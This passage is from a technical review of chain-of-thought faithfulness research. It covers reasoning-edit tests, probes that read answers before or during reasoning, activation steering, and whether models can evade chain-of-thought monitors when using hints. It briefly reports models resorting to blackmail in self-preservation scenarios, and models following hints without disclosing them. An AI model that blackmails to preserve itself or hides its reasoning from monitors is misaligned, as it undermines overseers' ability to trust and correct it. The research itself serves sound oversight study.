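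In their final experiment, Kang and colleagues tested whether the edit itself had changed how the model worked. A model's attention heads may put less weight on a wrong number than on a correct one. The researchers recorded the attention weights from unedited additions and forced the model to use them on the edited text. For one of the addition steps, the model then followed the altered number in 73.3% of cases (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), compared with 21.1% when it computed its own attention weights. Forcing attention weights from other edited runs gave 14.7%, so the rise did not come merely from fixing the weights.

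So the model probably uses this step much more in ordinary additions than the simple edit suggests. The edit changes how the model works, and the test measures this changed process instead of the usual one. The result covers one model and a very easy task, but any model that can detect a planted mistake could show the same effect.

Kang and colleagues found signs of both computation and justification in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. The same step often showed signs of computation with some numbers and of justification with others, so it would be misleading to call the model's reasoning as a whole one or the other.

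Researchers can avoid planting implausible text by using only text that the model writes itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite the rest of their reasoning many times from a chosen point, then compared runs with and without a given sentence. On decision-making tasks, hand-made edits had small and unstable effects compared with this resampling. In scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did, even though they looked like the motive.

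The same problem arises with the forum comment "Nobody here wants you". Suppose a tester inserts "this is a friendly invitation" into the model's reasoning, and the model still answers "harmful". The model can reread the comment, so this result is weak evidence about how it used its original reasoning. A subtler change, such as describing the comment as blunt advice instead of exclusion, would be a better test because the comment doesn't settle which description is right.

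### Testing only correct answers

Many experiments keep only the questions that the model originally answered correctly. Jia and Mu, who also required at least three steps of reasoning, kept 7,691 of 11,390 questions, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane kept 120 of 250 for their smaller model. Filtering the questions makes errors easy to score, but it changes which reasoning the experiment measures. Pan and Pan (2026) give a formula for the difference in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*.

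Let C be 1 if the original answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the answer changed as it should after the edit. The rate among correct answers minus the rate among all answers is

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where Cov(A, C) is the covariance, the average of A × C minus the product of the two separate averages. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. Its answer changes appropriately on 30 of those 50 and on 20 of the other 50. The rate is 50% for all questions and 60% for the correct ones. The formula gives the same difference, since (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.10.

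Pan and Pan measured this difference by changing an intermediate value in arithmetic problems, for which they could calculate the correct new answer. On 1,000 problems, GLM-5.3 changed its answer appropriately 50.7% of the time overall and 58.1% of the time when its original answer was correct, a difference of 7.4 percentage points. The difference was 6.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For two other models it was 1.6 and 2.4 points, which could have been chance. Problems with fewer operations were easier both to answer and to redo after the change, which accounted for 43% of GLM-5.3's difference.

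These percentages may not carry over to other experiments. Pan and Pan presented each altered problem as a new task, so the model had to do the new calculation correctly to change its answer appropriately. Skill at arithmetic would therefore raise both scores. Editing the model's own reasoning could create the opposite bias, because the questions a model answers correctly may more often be ones it could have answered without reasoning, and edits affect those answers least.

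For labels such as "harmful", testers can avoid the problem simply by including every comment. They don't need to know which labels were right, because the tests compare the model's label after an edit with its label before the edit.

### Larger models and easier tasks

Lanham and colleagues also tested how often models of different sizes changed their answers when the reasoning was removed. On seven of the eight collections, a 13-billion-parameter model did so more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. In a separate test on addition problems, answers changed less often for larger models and, at every model size, for easier sums. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little accuracy from reasoning, so dependence on it was often greatest at an intermediate size.

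The comparison shows that stronger models can do without their reasoning on more questions, but it doesn't establish that larger models write less faithful reasoning. A model that can get the right answer without reasoning will tend to give the same answer with it, so a measure based on changed answers partly measures accuracy. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) raise this objection in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* and also examine whether the pattern holds outside the one family of models in the original study.

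### When the task requires the reasoning

If a model cannot reach an answer without written steps, the label must depend on them, as the argument from the limited number of layers predicts. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested this with hints in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They gave Gemini models difficult science questions with either a simple hint, which named a wrong option outright, or a complex one, which the model had to work out, according to Dhoot and Hao (2026) in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*.

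A complex hint might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which is C. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but they chose the option a complex hint indicated about as rarely as they did with no hint. When they did follow a complex hint, they worked it out in their written reasoning.

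Dhoot and Hao repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, using 60 questions per model that the model could usually answer. With simple hints, every model picked the hinted wrong option without mentioning the hint more often than it picked that option by chance. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points. As they point out, the experiment cannot show whether models did not follow complex hints because they could not work them out or because they were less inclined to follow them.

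They then measured how much each model needed written reasoning by subtracting its accuracy at working out a hint immediately from its accuracy with reasoning. This need varied by model as well as by task. Most models needed to write out multiplications of large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Almost all models could solve short elimination puzzles immediately, while OLMo3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B needed to write out the working. Models usually wrote out the working even when they did not need it. For every combination of model and task, they left it out in at most 30% of the cases where they followed the hint.

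METR's experiment, in which models almost always revealed their use of complex clues, supports the same conclusion using a finer scale. METR measured the probability that each model assigned to a clue's answer when it had to respond without reasoning. That probability was at least 99% for the professor's opinion, the answer in the metadata and the exposed grading code, so the models could use these clues without writing anything about them. Much of the failure to mention clues in the hint test therefore comes from clues that a model can use in a single pass. For clues with a probability of 70% or less, an automatic judge found that the reasoning either showed the main steps or acknowledged the clue more than 97% of the time.

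A tester should therefore first measure whether the model needs its reasoning for a given kind of label, by comparing the accuracy of the labels it gives with and without reasoning. The result applies only to the model tested, because training can change how much a model's labels depend on its reasoning. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, showed that special training can produce a model whose reasoning plays no part in its decision.

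## Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

Editing a model's reasoning can change how the model works, which makes the results hard to interpret. A probe avoids this problem because it reads the model's activations without changing them. If it can predict the label from activations recorded just before the model starts writing, the label may already be determined by then. Cox and colleagues tried this on small chat models, then altered the activations to see whether the labels would change.

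### A probe built from two averages

They used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds:

- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima
- whether a statement fits a set of clues, such as the order of three books on a shelf
- whether an action is socially acceptable
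- whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up"

Every prompt contained four worked examples with reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The model had to choose option A or B, and the software randomly decided which letter meant yes, so any tendency of the model to pick one letter would not help a probe for "yes". For each task, the researchers used 500 questions to build the probe and another 500 to test it. They recorded the activations at the final colon, the last token before the reasoning.

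The probe is a difference of means, like the toy probe for harmful comments earlier. For a given layer, let μ_yes be the average activations on the training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, and μ_no the average on those it answered with no. The probe's direction is

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

A new question with activations x gets the score (x · w) / (|x| |w|), which is the cosine of the angle between x and w and ranges from −1 to 1. Here x · w is the weighted sum that a basic probe calculates, and |x| and |w| are the lengths of x and w.

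Suppose the yes questions average (3, 2) and the no questions average (1, 4). Then w is the difference, (2, −2). For a new question at x = (3, 1), x · w is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4. The lengths of x and w are about 3.16 and 2.83, and dividing 4 by their product gives a score of about 0.45. A question at (1, 3) scores about −0.45. One at (6, 2) also scores about 0.45, because the cosine doesn't depend on the length of x.

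### How well the probes predicted the answers

The table gives the AUROC for each model's final answers on the test questions, using its best layer. The figures in brackets show how many percentage points the model's accuracy rose or fell when it reasoned first.

| Model | Anachronisms | Logical deduction | Social judgements | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (+4.1) | 0.688 (−0.2) | 0.996 (+2.6) | 0.924 (+9.2) |
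| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (+0.4) | 0.878 (+24.2) | 0.996 (−1.2) | 0.956 (+11.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (−10.4) | 0.707 (+3.4) | 0.993 (−0.4) | 0.808 (+7.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (0.0) | 0.690 (+10.8) | 0.998 (−1.4) | 0.903 (+11.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (+11.8) | 0.778 (+10.2) | 0.998 (−0.6) | 0.961 (+7.4) |

The probes were nearly perfect on anachronisms and social judgements, where reasoning barely changed average accuracy. They were weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning raised average accuracy by 9.7 points. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out their answers to deduction problems while they write.

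The pattern does not always hold for individual models. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and also had the highest AUROC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. With random sampling, a weak model's reasoning may lead to different answers in different runs, and no probe could predict which answer a given run will produce. A low AUROC can therefore mean either that the reasoning is useful or just that it is erratic.

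On anachronisms, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 87.0% with reasoning, yet the probe predicted the reasoned answers perfectly before the model had written any reasoning. The likely explanation is that the two prompts differed. For the direct answers, Cox and colleagues also removed the reasoning from the worked examples, so some of the improvement may have come from the model reading the reasoning in those examples rather than writing its own.

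### The probe follows the model's mistakes

The models were usually right, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would also predict their answers fairly well. Gemma 2 9B was right on 87.8% of the anachronism questions. Assume that yes and no are equally common, that the model errs equally often in both directions, and that the probe perfectly scores each question 1 if the correct answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Given one question the model answered with yes and one it answered with no, the probe ranks the pair correctly if both answers are right, which has probability 0.878 × 0.878, or 0.771. If exactly one is right, which has probability 2 × 0.878 × 0.122, or 0.214, the scores tie, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.771 + 0.107 = 0.878.

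If all the errors went in one direction, the figure would be about 0.90. The probe's AUROC was 0.999, so it must have predicted most of the model's mistakes as well. The gap is even wider for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which answered only 67.2% of these questions correctly while its probe reached 0.988.

That still doesn't show that the activations contain a finished answer. If old-fashioned wording makes a model miss an iPhone, a probe could predict the mistake from the wording alone. To interpret each direction, Cox and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that turns the model's top-layer activations into token scores. Some of the highest-scoring tokens made sense, such as "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for unacceptable actions, but many did not, such as "awtextra" and "fortawesome". Cox and colleagues conclude that the probes probably detect general concepts, such as impossibility,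 which determine the answer in context. On that reading, the activations contain a judgement before the model starts writing, but not necessarily a label.

### An early answer that text can override

Cox and colleagues also ran two of the text-editing tests described earlier, on 50 correct responses per model and task. In one, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. These are the lowest and highest shares of answers that changed across the five models:

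| Task | Reasoning removed | Misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social judgements | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The probes were almost perfect on anachronisms, and removing the reasoning changed few answers, but misleading reasoning changed most answers. These results are compatible because the model can use both the question and the text that follows it when it produces the label. Suppose its early judgement adds 2 points in favour of yes. Its own reasoning might add 3 more, an ellipsis in place of that reasoning would add nothing, and misleading reasoning would subtract 3. The totals are 5, 2 and −1, so only the misleading reasoning changes the answer to no. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed early but "held defeasibly".

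An almost perfect AUROC therefore shows that the model's own reasoning rarely overturned its early judgement, but it doesn't rule out that the reasoning could have done so. Judgements about anachronisms may be easy to override because one false statement, such as a wrong date for an invention, settles the question. A social judgement usually rests on several considerations, and a small edit leaves most of them in place.

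The removal results also raise doubts about what the weak probe results on logical deduction show. Probes on three of the models had an AUROC of about 0.7, yet removing the reasoning changed only 0% to 2% of those models' answers. If the models had worked out their answers by writing the reasoning, removing it should have changed more of them. The models may have computed the answer in one pass when they had to give it, after the point where the probe was applied. Or they may have favoured one answer, which would keep the number of changes low among responses chosen for being correct.

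### Steering the answer

A probe may detect information that the model never uses. To test for this, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at one layer:

x′ = x + αw.

A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative α towards no. They chose questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer, increasing the strength in steps of 2 up to 20. They stopped earlier if the output became too garbled to contain a readable answer.

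A strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so they also steered with random directions of the same length as w and at right angles to it. In the toy example, w is (2, −2) and (2, 2) is one such direction. Starting from (3, 1), subtracting w gives (1, 3), which looks like a no question. Subtracting (2, 2) gives (1, −1). This moves the activations just as far, but x · w is still 4, so they have not moved towards no.

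Steering with the probe's direction changed the answer in more than half of cases and was more effective than the control, steering with random directions, for every chat model and task. But the control often had a substantial effect too, levelling off at around 50%, the rate expected from random guessing on a two-way question. The difference was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random directions disrupted these larger models less.

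### Invented premises and conclusions that do not follow

When steering produced a wrong answer, the model still wrote reasoning before it. GPT-5-mini sorted these texts by whether the stated premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

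A logical deduction puzzle about three golfers illustrates confabulation. The clues were that Mya finished below Ada and Mel finished above Ada, and the model had to judge whether Ada came first. When steered towards yes, Qwen 2.5 1.5B reversed the second clue, writing that because Mel finished above Ada, Ada finished above Mel. It then concluded that Ada had beaten both of the others, which follows from the first clue and the reversed one.

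In non-entailment, the model states the facts correctly but gives an answer that doesn't follow from them. In a question about a fruit stand, Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows the model can still reason under steering, because it has to choose false premises that support the wrong answer. They also argue that non-entailment shows steering can change the answer without acting through the text. But these two categories made up less than half of a random sample of 200 texts that the judge graded twice. The first grading found 108 hallucinations, 47 confabulations, 40 non-entailments and 5 cases of sound reasoning, and the second gave the same category for 81.5% of the texts. Hallucination, which combines false premises with a conclusion that doesn't follow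 from them, is what a general breakdown would look like, and it became more common as the steering got stronger.

Some of the confabulations are also debatable. Qwen 2.5 1.5B defended "telling on people" by equating it with whistleblowing. The judge counted this as a false premise, but it could also be a generous reading of a vague phrase.

### Whether steering creates what it is meant to reveal

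Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token after the prompt, including the tokens that stated its answer. Steering towards "no" at those tokens could change the answer regardless of the written reasoning. So when a steered model's answer doesn't follow from its reasoning, that doesn't show that an early judgement bypasses the reasoning in ordinary use.

Confabulation has a similar alternative explanation. If the direction represents something like "impossible" or "inappropriate", adding it at every token could bias each statement toward that meaning as the model writes it. The model might then be reasoning normally from distorted information rather than inventing premises to support an answer it has already chosen. This explanation is less convincing when the false premise has to fit the question closely, as in the golf example, but it remains possible.

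The intervention also started only after the colon, so it never altered the activations from which the probe had read the early answer. A more direct test would be to change the activations only at the colon and then let the model continue normally. Another test would be to steer the model during the reasoning and stop steering before the answer. If the wrong answers persisted, the steering would have to be causing them through the text or through activations computed while the model wrote it.

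### Correctness in multiple-choice questions

One direction can represent a choice between two answers, but a choice among four needs something more, such as a separate judgement of each option. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a workshop study, found signs of such separate judgements in three model families. A "correctness direction" in the activations at an option's last few tokens, and at the delimiter that follows, represents whether the model treats that option as correct. Steering along this direction made the models confabulate reasoning for whichever option the researchers had chosen. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics, which is consistent with the weaker probe results on logical deduction.

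Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a similar signal when models answered directly. They trained probes on school science questions to predict whether Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B would choose an option, using the activations at the line break after it. In the middle and later layers, the same probes ranked the options perfectly on a much simpler task, in which the model only had to repeat a colour named in the prompt.

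In a further experiment, Wong and colleagues separated the chosen option from its letter by shuffling the letters but leaving the options in the same order. Right after the last option, a probe could still predict which position in the list the model would choose, but not which letter it would give. A probe could read the letter only in late layers, close to the point where the model had to write it. So a model can settle the content of a label before the label itself, and a probe trained to predict the letter could miss an early choice.

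### When no early answer is readable

On some other tasks, probes find no sign of the answer before the reasoning begins. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles that require following a chain of rules to pick one of several candidates. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them with written reasoning. Before the reasoning, the probe identified the model's final answer 17.8% of the time, about the same as chance (18.0%). Larger probes used their extra capacity to memorise the training puzzles. The largest matched up to 95.9% of the training answers, but no probe exceeded 19.3% on new puzzles.

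A probe can also fail because it isn't sensitive enough. Han and colleagues checked for this on MMLU, a broad academic test, by adding an artificial signal for the answer to the activations. With the signal at a tenth of its full strength, the probe recovered the answer 88.2% of the time, compared with 26.6% without the signal and 25% by chance. The probe could therefore detect an answer encoded in that form, but the model may have encoded its own answer differently.

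### Reasoning models

The five models in the main experiment are small and date from 2024, and none had the training that makes reasoning models write at length. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task steering had almost no more effect than the random directions did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes such models rely more on what they write.

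The failure could also lie in the method. GPT-OSS-20B has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the network's components. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left this model out of their steering experiments because they thought its design needed a different technique. Han and colleagues had a similar problem with Qwen3.5-4B, where steering changed none of 400 answers even when they applied it right where the model gave its answer. They therefore drew no conclusion from the result and did not treat it as evidence against Cox and colleagues.

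Steering worked better on the two reasoning models that Esakkiraja and colleagues tested, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, an outside function such as a search or a volume control. A probe predicted the decision before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks. The researchers then steered with a difference of means, as Cox and colleagues had done. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 26% and 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions and between 11% and 79% of GLM-Z1-9B's, depending on the benchmark and the direction of steering. Steering with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none, a much clearer control result than the one for the small chat models.

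In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available function set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models categorized cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool on one of the benchmarks. They agreed on the category of 58 cases, and attributed 53 of these to invented facts, settings or user intentions. Some invention was almost unavoidable, however. Without steering, the model had declined to call a tool in these cases, often because no tool suited the request or the user had left out necessary details.

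Qwen3-4B can also run with its reasoning switched off, and the same steering then reversed only 18% to 29% of its decisions. If the early decision determined the action independently of the text, steering should have worked about as well in both modes. The stronger effect with reasoning suggests that the steering works partly through the text, although a longer output also gives it more tokens to act on.

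The decision closest to a harmfulness label is whether to refuse a request. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the activations at the first token of the reasoning in four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B. The probes predicted whether the final response would be a refusal with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC was 0.94 when harmful and harmless requests were pooled, so an early decision can be readable in this model for some tasks.

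As a control, Ri and colleagues trained a classifier on the first word of the reasoning. It did little better than chance, so the first word alone does not give away the label. The probe may still have mostly detected the subject of the request, which a classifier trained on the words of the request would have tested.

They also compared the models' responses with reasoning on and off, drawing 32 responses per request in each mode. The majority decision was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of the requests, depending on the model and the kind of request. Where it changed, reasoning made three models more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

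## Reading the answer while the reasoning is being written

A probe applied only before the reasoning cannot show when a model reaches a label that it works out while writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore took probe readings throughout the reasoning and compared them with what a reader could tell from the text so far. They call reasoning performative if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working on the question.

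The study used two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The multiple-choice questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, where most questions test recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, where most need several steps of reasoning.

### Three readers of a partial chain of thought

Boppana and colleagues cut the reasoning off at many points and used three methods to predict the letter that the model would finally give, right or wrong:

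- **An attention probe** combines the activations from all the tokens so far.
- **A forced answer** comes from the model itself. The researchers closed the reasoning, wrote the start of an answer and compared the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D.
- **A monitor**, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text. Its prompt told it not to solve the question, but to look for phrases such as "this seems correct", and to output "N/A" if the text did not yet favour an option.

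A forced answer can include some additional computation, because the model runs a few more passes before it gives the letter. The probe uses only activations that the model has already computed. The monitor's score starts low partly because it is instructed to favor "N/A" over an early guess.

### Attention pooling

Cox and colleagues could use the activations at a single token because their probe always read the same one, the colon before the reasoning. A probe that has to work anywhere in a long text may read a word such as "the", where the activations may have little to do with the answer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two simple alternatives, using only the last token or scoring every token and averaging the scores. An attention probe instead learns which tokens to use.

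It has a trained list of numbers called a query, q. If token i has activations xᵢ, its relevance score is q · xᵢ. The probe turns the scores into weights that sum to 1,

aᵢ = exp(q · xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ),

and a linear classifier then reads the weighted average Σ aᵢxᵢ.

Suppose three tokens have the activations (3, 2), (0, −1) and (0, −1). The first number is high where the model has just compared the options, and the second is positive for option B and negative for option A. The query (1, 0) gives relevance scores of 3, 0 and 0, and weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The weighted average of the second number is about 1.73, which indicates B. A plain average gives 0, and the last token alone gives −1, which indicates A. Sarfati and colleagues write that pooling recovers signal that no single position retains.

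For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the best attention probe predicted the final letter with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions, compared with 31.9% for the best single-token probe. The average includes late positions, where the text may already state the answer.

Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%, about chance. They conclude that the real probe reads the answer from the activations instead of computing it. This control is weak because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so even a probe that could compute answers would have scored at chance.

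### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final letter well from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could not do so until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved at more similar rates.

To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose. In a simplified version, suppose that the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over the whole reasoning and the monitor's from 5% to 95%. The rises are 0.10 and 0.90, so the performativity rate is 0.80. These are the measured rates:

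| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, the rate on hard questions is still about half the rate on easy ones.

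The rate can be near zero even when the probe can read something that the text does not reveal. If the probe stayed 25 points ahead of the monitor throughout, both would improve equally fast and the rate would be zero. The probe and the forced answers were somewhat ahead of the monitor on GPQA-Diamond too.

The probes were also weaker on GPQA-Diamond, because Boppana and colleagues had trained them only on MMLU. The probes' average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. Their weakness probably doesn't explain the low rates, since forced answering needs no training and gave similar rates.

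Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions illustrate the difference. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% from the start and did not change while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

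### Model size

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment on four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The best probe's average accuracy rose with model size, from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 64% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion and 73% at 32 billion. The gap between probe and monitor was narrower for the small models, especially in the first half of the reasoning. This fits Lanham and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models need their reasoning on fewer questions.

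The evidence for this ordering is mixed. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, probes at many layers failed to find the answer, possibly because the probes' training was unstable. DeepSeek-R1's text also caught up with its probe faster than the small models' text did.

### Backtracking and reconsideration

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". To test whether such phrases are performative, Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step where the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. They then selected the responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. On MMLU, these made up 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses.

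In these confident responses, 2.0% of reasoning steps were marked, compared with 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3% and 9.6%. Marked steps were therefore about half as common in confident responses, which is a weaker result than the abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. Confident responses may also come from easier questions, which give a model less to reconsider.

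If these phrases reflected a change inside the model, the probe's reading should shift at about the same time. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift as at other times. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the phrases seemed to come before the shifts. The results also changed with the length of the window, so Boppana and colleagues draw no conclusion about which comes first.

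### Stopping early

The probe's confidence closely matched its accuracy, so it could be used to decide when to stop the reasoning. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy, presumably for other thresholds.

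In this set-up, the probe's prediction replaces the model's own answer. The saved computation is useful as long as the probe is usually right, even if the model had not settled on an answer.

### Early answers that do not last

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made three open models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and science questions. They kept only responses where reasoning had made a large difference. The model's confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and the reasoning after it rarely changed the answer. The boundary came after about 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. Its position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, unlike in Boppana and colleagues' results. The way responses were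 selected may partly explain this difference, since it removed questions that a model could answer by recall.

As a check, they changed a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the changes came after the boundary, and in 61% when the changes came before it. The comparison is uneven because when they changed the earlier numbers, they also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text in which to recover.

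On long additions, forced answers were much less stable. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested three training stages of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3. The models were often right when forced to answer immediately after the prompt, but accuracy fell sharply once the reasoning began and recovered only near the end. Dalton counted a model as committed once all its later forced answers were correct. Halfway through the reasoning, no combination of writing model and answering model met this standard in more than 18.8% of cases.

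A model forced to answer partway through a sum may give a partial result. Boppana and colleagues saw something similar in their distilled 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, whose forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning. A correct early answer therefore shows that the model can produce the answer at that point, but not that it has stopped considering others.

Some answers are not readable early in the reasoning. According to *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), precise answers become readable only near the end, and earlier signals reflect a vague impression of the answer. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that choose between acting and abstaining, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, compared with 0.63 for a classifier that used only text. The probes' AUROC reached 0.976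 at the end, but by then the activations may simply contain information copied from the written reasoning.

### The next mention or the final answer

When a model weighs several candidates in its reasoning, it has to name them. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information used to produce that name. Han and colleagues argue that a probe for the final answer may pick up this information when the candidate about to be named is also the one the model ends up choosing.

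In their rule-chain puzzles, the probe's accuracy was high only briefly. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first named the answer in its conclusion, the probe identified that answer 18% of the time, about chance. Accuracy rose to 39% at four tokens before and 86% at one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after.

To separate the two signals, Han and colleagues used moments when the model was about to name a candidate it would not choose. For example, the final answer might be Mira, but the next name in the reasoning is Theo. At the token before "Theo", they trained one probe to predict the next name and another of the same kind to predict the final answer. They used only the first such moment in each response, and only if the model had not yet named the correct candidate.

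With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next name is never the final answer at these moments, so a probe that had learned only to exclude the final answer would be right 1/(K − 1) of the time. Han and colleagues subtract these baselines, averaged over the puzzles, to get the emission gap:

gap = [accuracy for next name − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy for final answer − average of 1/K].

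For Qwen3.5-4B, the accuracies were 0.966 and 0.221 and the baselines 0.234 and 0.186. The gap is therefore

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697.

Han and colleagues report 0.696, the median gap from three training runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.575.

The probe for the final answer may have missed a faint signal. When Han and colleagues added an artificial signal to the activations, the probe's accuracy was 31.7% at a tenth of full strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth, not far above the 22.1% without it. The model may also not have worked out the answer yet, since these puzzles require several steps. The low accuracy is therefore unsurprising. The 96.6% result matters more because it shows how strongly activations can encode a candidate that the model is about to mention and then reject.

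### The opposite result in Qwen3-8B

Han and colleagues then ran a test much closer to the one by Boppana and colleagues, using an attention probe on Qwen3-8B's reasoning about MMLU questions. They tested every point where the next option letter in the text differed from the final answer. Here the final answer was easier to read than the next letter. The probe for the final answer beat a baseline that always picks the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, and the probe for the next letter beat it by 23.0.

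The probe for the final answer was still 40.2 points above the baseline before the model had mentioned any letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5%, so it was not just detecting the correct answer. The two margins are not fully comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response and is therefore easier to predict than the next letter mentioned, which keeps changing.

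The puzzles and this test differ in the model, the questions, the positions and the probe. Han and colleagues ran both models on both tasks to find out which difference mattered, but the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on the puzzles.

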